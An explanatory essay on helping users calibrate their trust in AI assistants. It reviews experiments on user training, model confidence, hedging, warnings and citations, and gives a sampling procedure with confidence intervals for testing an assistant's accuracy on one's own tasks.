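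The first task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. The AI got 79.0% right, people alone got 78.5%, and people with the AI but no training got 77.2%. Trained people got 82.6%. They also used the AI's answer more often, but greater trust alone can't explain the result, because always following the AI would have given only 79%, so they must have had some idea of when to follow it. Trained people who were also shown a recommendation on each photograph got 79.9%, which was not clearly better than people with the AI but no training.

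The second job was closer to using a general-purpose assistant. Participants answered exam questions with GPT-3.5, in subjects that the researchers had chosen because its accuracy varied between them. Training made no difference: participants got 74.4% of questions right with it and 75.0% without it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants could already tell when to be careful from GPT-3.5's explanations, which sometimes expressed uncertainty. Participants also had less to gain from distrusting GPT-3.5. They got only 53% right by themselves, so they might have done no better without it even in a subject where it was worse than usual.

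Everyone in both jobs, trained or not, first saw a card about the AI's performance. For traffic lights, the card listed the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photograph, such as 62% for those with one to four lights and 86% for those with none. The experiments therefore measured what effect the rules had on people who had already seen the card, and can't show how much the card itself helped.

Users may not discover an AI's weak areas unaided. In earlier work that Mozannar and colleagues describe, participants had to work these out from examples. Only half described them correctly, and that half performed significantly better than the rest.

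### Doubt about single answers

An assistant can also express doubt about individual answers, so no one has to list its weak tasks in advance. If it hedged on most of its day plans but few of its grammar corrections, the student could learn from the hedges alone that it is less reliable at planning days than at correcting grammar.

Language models have some of the information needed to help users adjust their trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

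Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, GPT-3.5's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% of the time. People reading its ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Results for the other two models were similar. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which may explain some of the overestimate, but it doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

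In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their internal confidence. People were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But on the exam questions, where participants also had to choose an answer, their choices were no more accurate. Most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%. Outside the experiment, a user who sees a hedge could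 look the answer up, which might make the hedge more useful.

Hedges did improve decisions in another experiment. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. People also answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers.

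The effect of an uncertainty cue depends on its form. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the markings instead of checking the answer themselves.

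*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers. It also cites evidence that citations can raise trust when they barely support the answer. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, even invented references raise trust until someone checks them.

The reliability of an assistant's hedges depends on how accurate its confidence is, which may vary by field. Suppose an assistant hedges whenever its internal confidence is below 70%. Its confidence averages 90% on both grammar and day plans, but it is right 90% of the time on grammar and 50% on day plans. It might hedge equally rarely on both, and a user who relied on its hedges would then trust both equally. The hedges could still help her tell a good day plan from a bad one, but they would not show her that the assistant is less reliable on day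 plans than on grammar.

The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested on exam questions were overconfident, while the one they tested on trivia was somewhat underconfident. These were different models, so the questions may not explain the difference. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found a much larger error when GPT-4.1 estimated learners' chances of getting each step of a problem right. Its estimates were 33 points too high on average, and 47 when it had more context. GPT-4.1 was predicting other people's work rather than its own, but the results show that a model can give precise probabilities that are almost useless for a particular task.

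### General warnings

In January 2026, ChatGPT's window displayed the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." A notice like this applies equally to every task, so it can't help people decide which answers to check first, even if they follow it.

Warning users that a chatbot may be unreliable may not lower their trust much. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a chatbot explained the use and risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half had first read a warning that the chatbot's sources were unknown and its information might be poor. Those who read the warning rated the chatbot's trustworthiness and the credibility of its information only about 0.14 and 0.12 standard deviations lower than the others did, differences that could easily be due to chance. Many had not taken in the warning, since 55% of all participants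 failed a question about what they had been told, but excluding those who failed did not change the result.

The chatbot's information about sunscreen was correct, so a warning that worked would have made people doubt a good answer. The researchers would also have needed to show some people wrong answers to find out whether warnings help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that more specific warnings, such as flags on particular statements, might work better.

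In a second experiment, 1,059 other people read the same information, attributed to either the chatbot or a scientist. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. The researchers recommend adding signs of expert oversight to AI answers. Putting such a sign on every answer would probably raise trust in all of them, but putting it only on answers an expert had reviewed would give users a reason to trust those more than the rest.

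### Separate modes, names and voices

A company could also split its assistant into visibly separate modes, such as writing and planning. Biswas and colleagues recommended something like this, with different controls for creative writing and structured reasoning, but did not test it.

Giving each function a separate identity does not necessarily help people judge it correctly. In the smart-home experiment, people who heard four voices distinguished the good rooms from the bad one less accurately than people who heard one voice. A mode could be more useful than a voice if its label included information about its reliability. Unlike a new name and colour, the label "Travel planner (check opening times)" gives users a reason to trust plans differently from essays.

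Biswas and colleagues also suggest several other aids that their experiment did not test. These include displays of an assistant's accuracy in each field, practice examples before a new kind of task, a running record such as "8/10 factual responses verified this session", and notices showing users how few examples their opinion rests on. The running record would need a separate count for each kind of task, or it would hide the differences between them.

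### Why nobody can publish a complete list

The trials in which descriptions and rules worked involved narrow tasks, such as identifying ten kinds of bird. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of tasks. A company could publish the assistant's accuracy on "travel", but that figure might cover both finding a famous museum and arranging five connecting trains. A user would have to guess which was closer to her request.

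Published figures also go out of date. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, which would let users correct their expectations without rediscovering the weak spots. This is practical for a bird classifier, but a company that updates its assistant often would have to repeat every test for each release. The program that Mozannar and colleagues used would also need new data on how people worked with the new version.

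### Testing a sample of cases

Users and organisations can avoid much of this problem by testing only the work they actually do. The following procedure takes an afternoon for a few kinds of task:

1. List the kinds of request that are frequent or where a mistake would be costly. Separate those that need different skills, such as finding opening times and fitting visits into a day.
2. For each kind, collect cases with answers that someone can check, such as last year's completed work. Pick them at random, because choosing memorable ones would probably make the sample too hard.
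3. Decide what counts as right, and write down how many the assistant is expected to get.
4. Give it the cases in the usual wording, with the usual settings. Record the version, the number right and whether it hedged on each answer.
5. Compare the result with how well the person who would otherwise do the work does on similar cases.
6. Repeat a small sample after each update.

The number right is only an estimate of the assistant's accuracy. A simple way to allow for luck is to add two right answers and two wrong ones to the count, then calculate a range:

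p = (right answers + 2) ÷ (cases + 4)

range = p ± 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ (cases + 4))

For nine right out of ten, p is 11 ÷ 14, or about 79%, and the range is 57% to 100%. About 95% of ranges calculated this way will contain the true accuracy. The table caps ranges at 100%.

| Share right in the sample | Range with 10 cases | Range with 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% to 61% | 19% to 44% |
| 60% | 31% to 84% | 46% to 73% |
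| 90% | 57% to 100% | 78% to 96% |
| 100% | 67% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

Ten cases per task are enough to find a large difference between tasks. If the assistant gets nine out of ten grammar questions right but only three out of ten day plans, it is almost certainly better at grammar, even though the margins of error overlap slightly. But the difference between scores of nine and six out of ten could easily be due to luck. With the same success rates over 50 cases per task, or 45 and 30 correct, the difference would be clear.

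If a user gets 65% of cases right on a task herself, nine correct answers out of ten from the assistant are not enough to establish that it is better than she is, but 45 out of 50 are. After nine out of ten, the assistant is probably better, so she can reasonably hand the task over if mistakes would do little harm. If they would do serious harm, she should test more cases first. An organisation with 12 kinds of task could start with ten cases of each, 120 in all, and use larger samples only where mistakes would do serious harm or the results are close.

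Testing many tasks also produces some lucky scores. If the assistant's true accuracy were 70% on all 12 tasks, it would still probably score nine or ten out of ten on about two of them. A second sample from those tasks would show whether they were really its best.

A perfect score does not rule out occasional serious failures. An assistant that fails 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 50 out of 50, so a perfect score is weak reassurance for a task where one error in 20 would be unacceptable. Small samples can also miss small drops in accuracy. If an update lowered accuracy from 90% to 80%, the assistant would still have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least eight out of ten right.

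A user can find out whether an assistant's hedges are informative on a particular task by recording how often its hedged and confident answers are right. If 36 of 40 confident answers were right but only 4 of 10 hedged ones were, she could check the hedged answers first. If both groups were right equally often, she could ignore the hedges on that task, even if they had been useful on another.

Some tasks have no answer that anyone can check in advance. The student can verify that a museum is open on Monday, but not that she will enjoy it. She could check a sample of opening times to learn how far to trust that part of a plan, but the results would be much weaker evidence about the rest.
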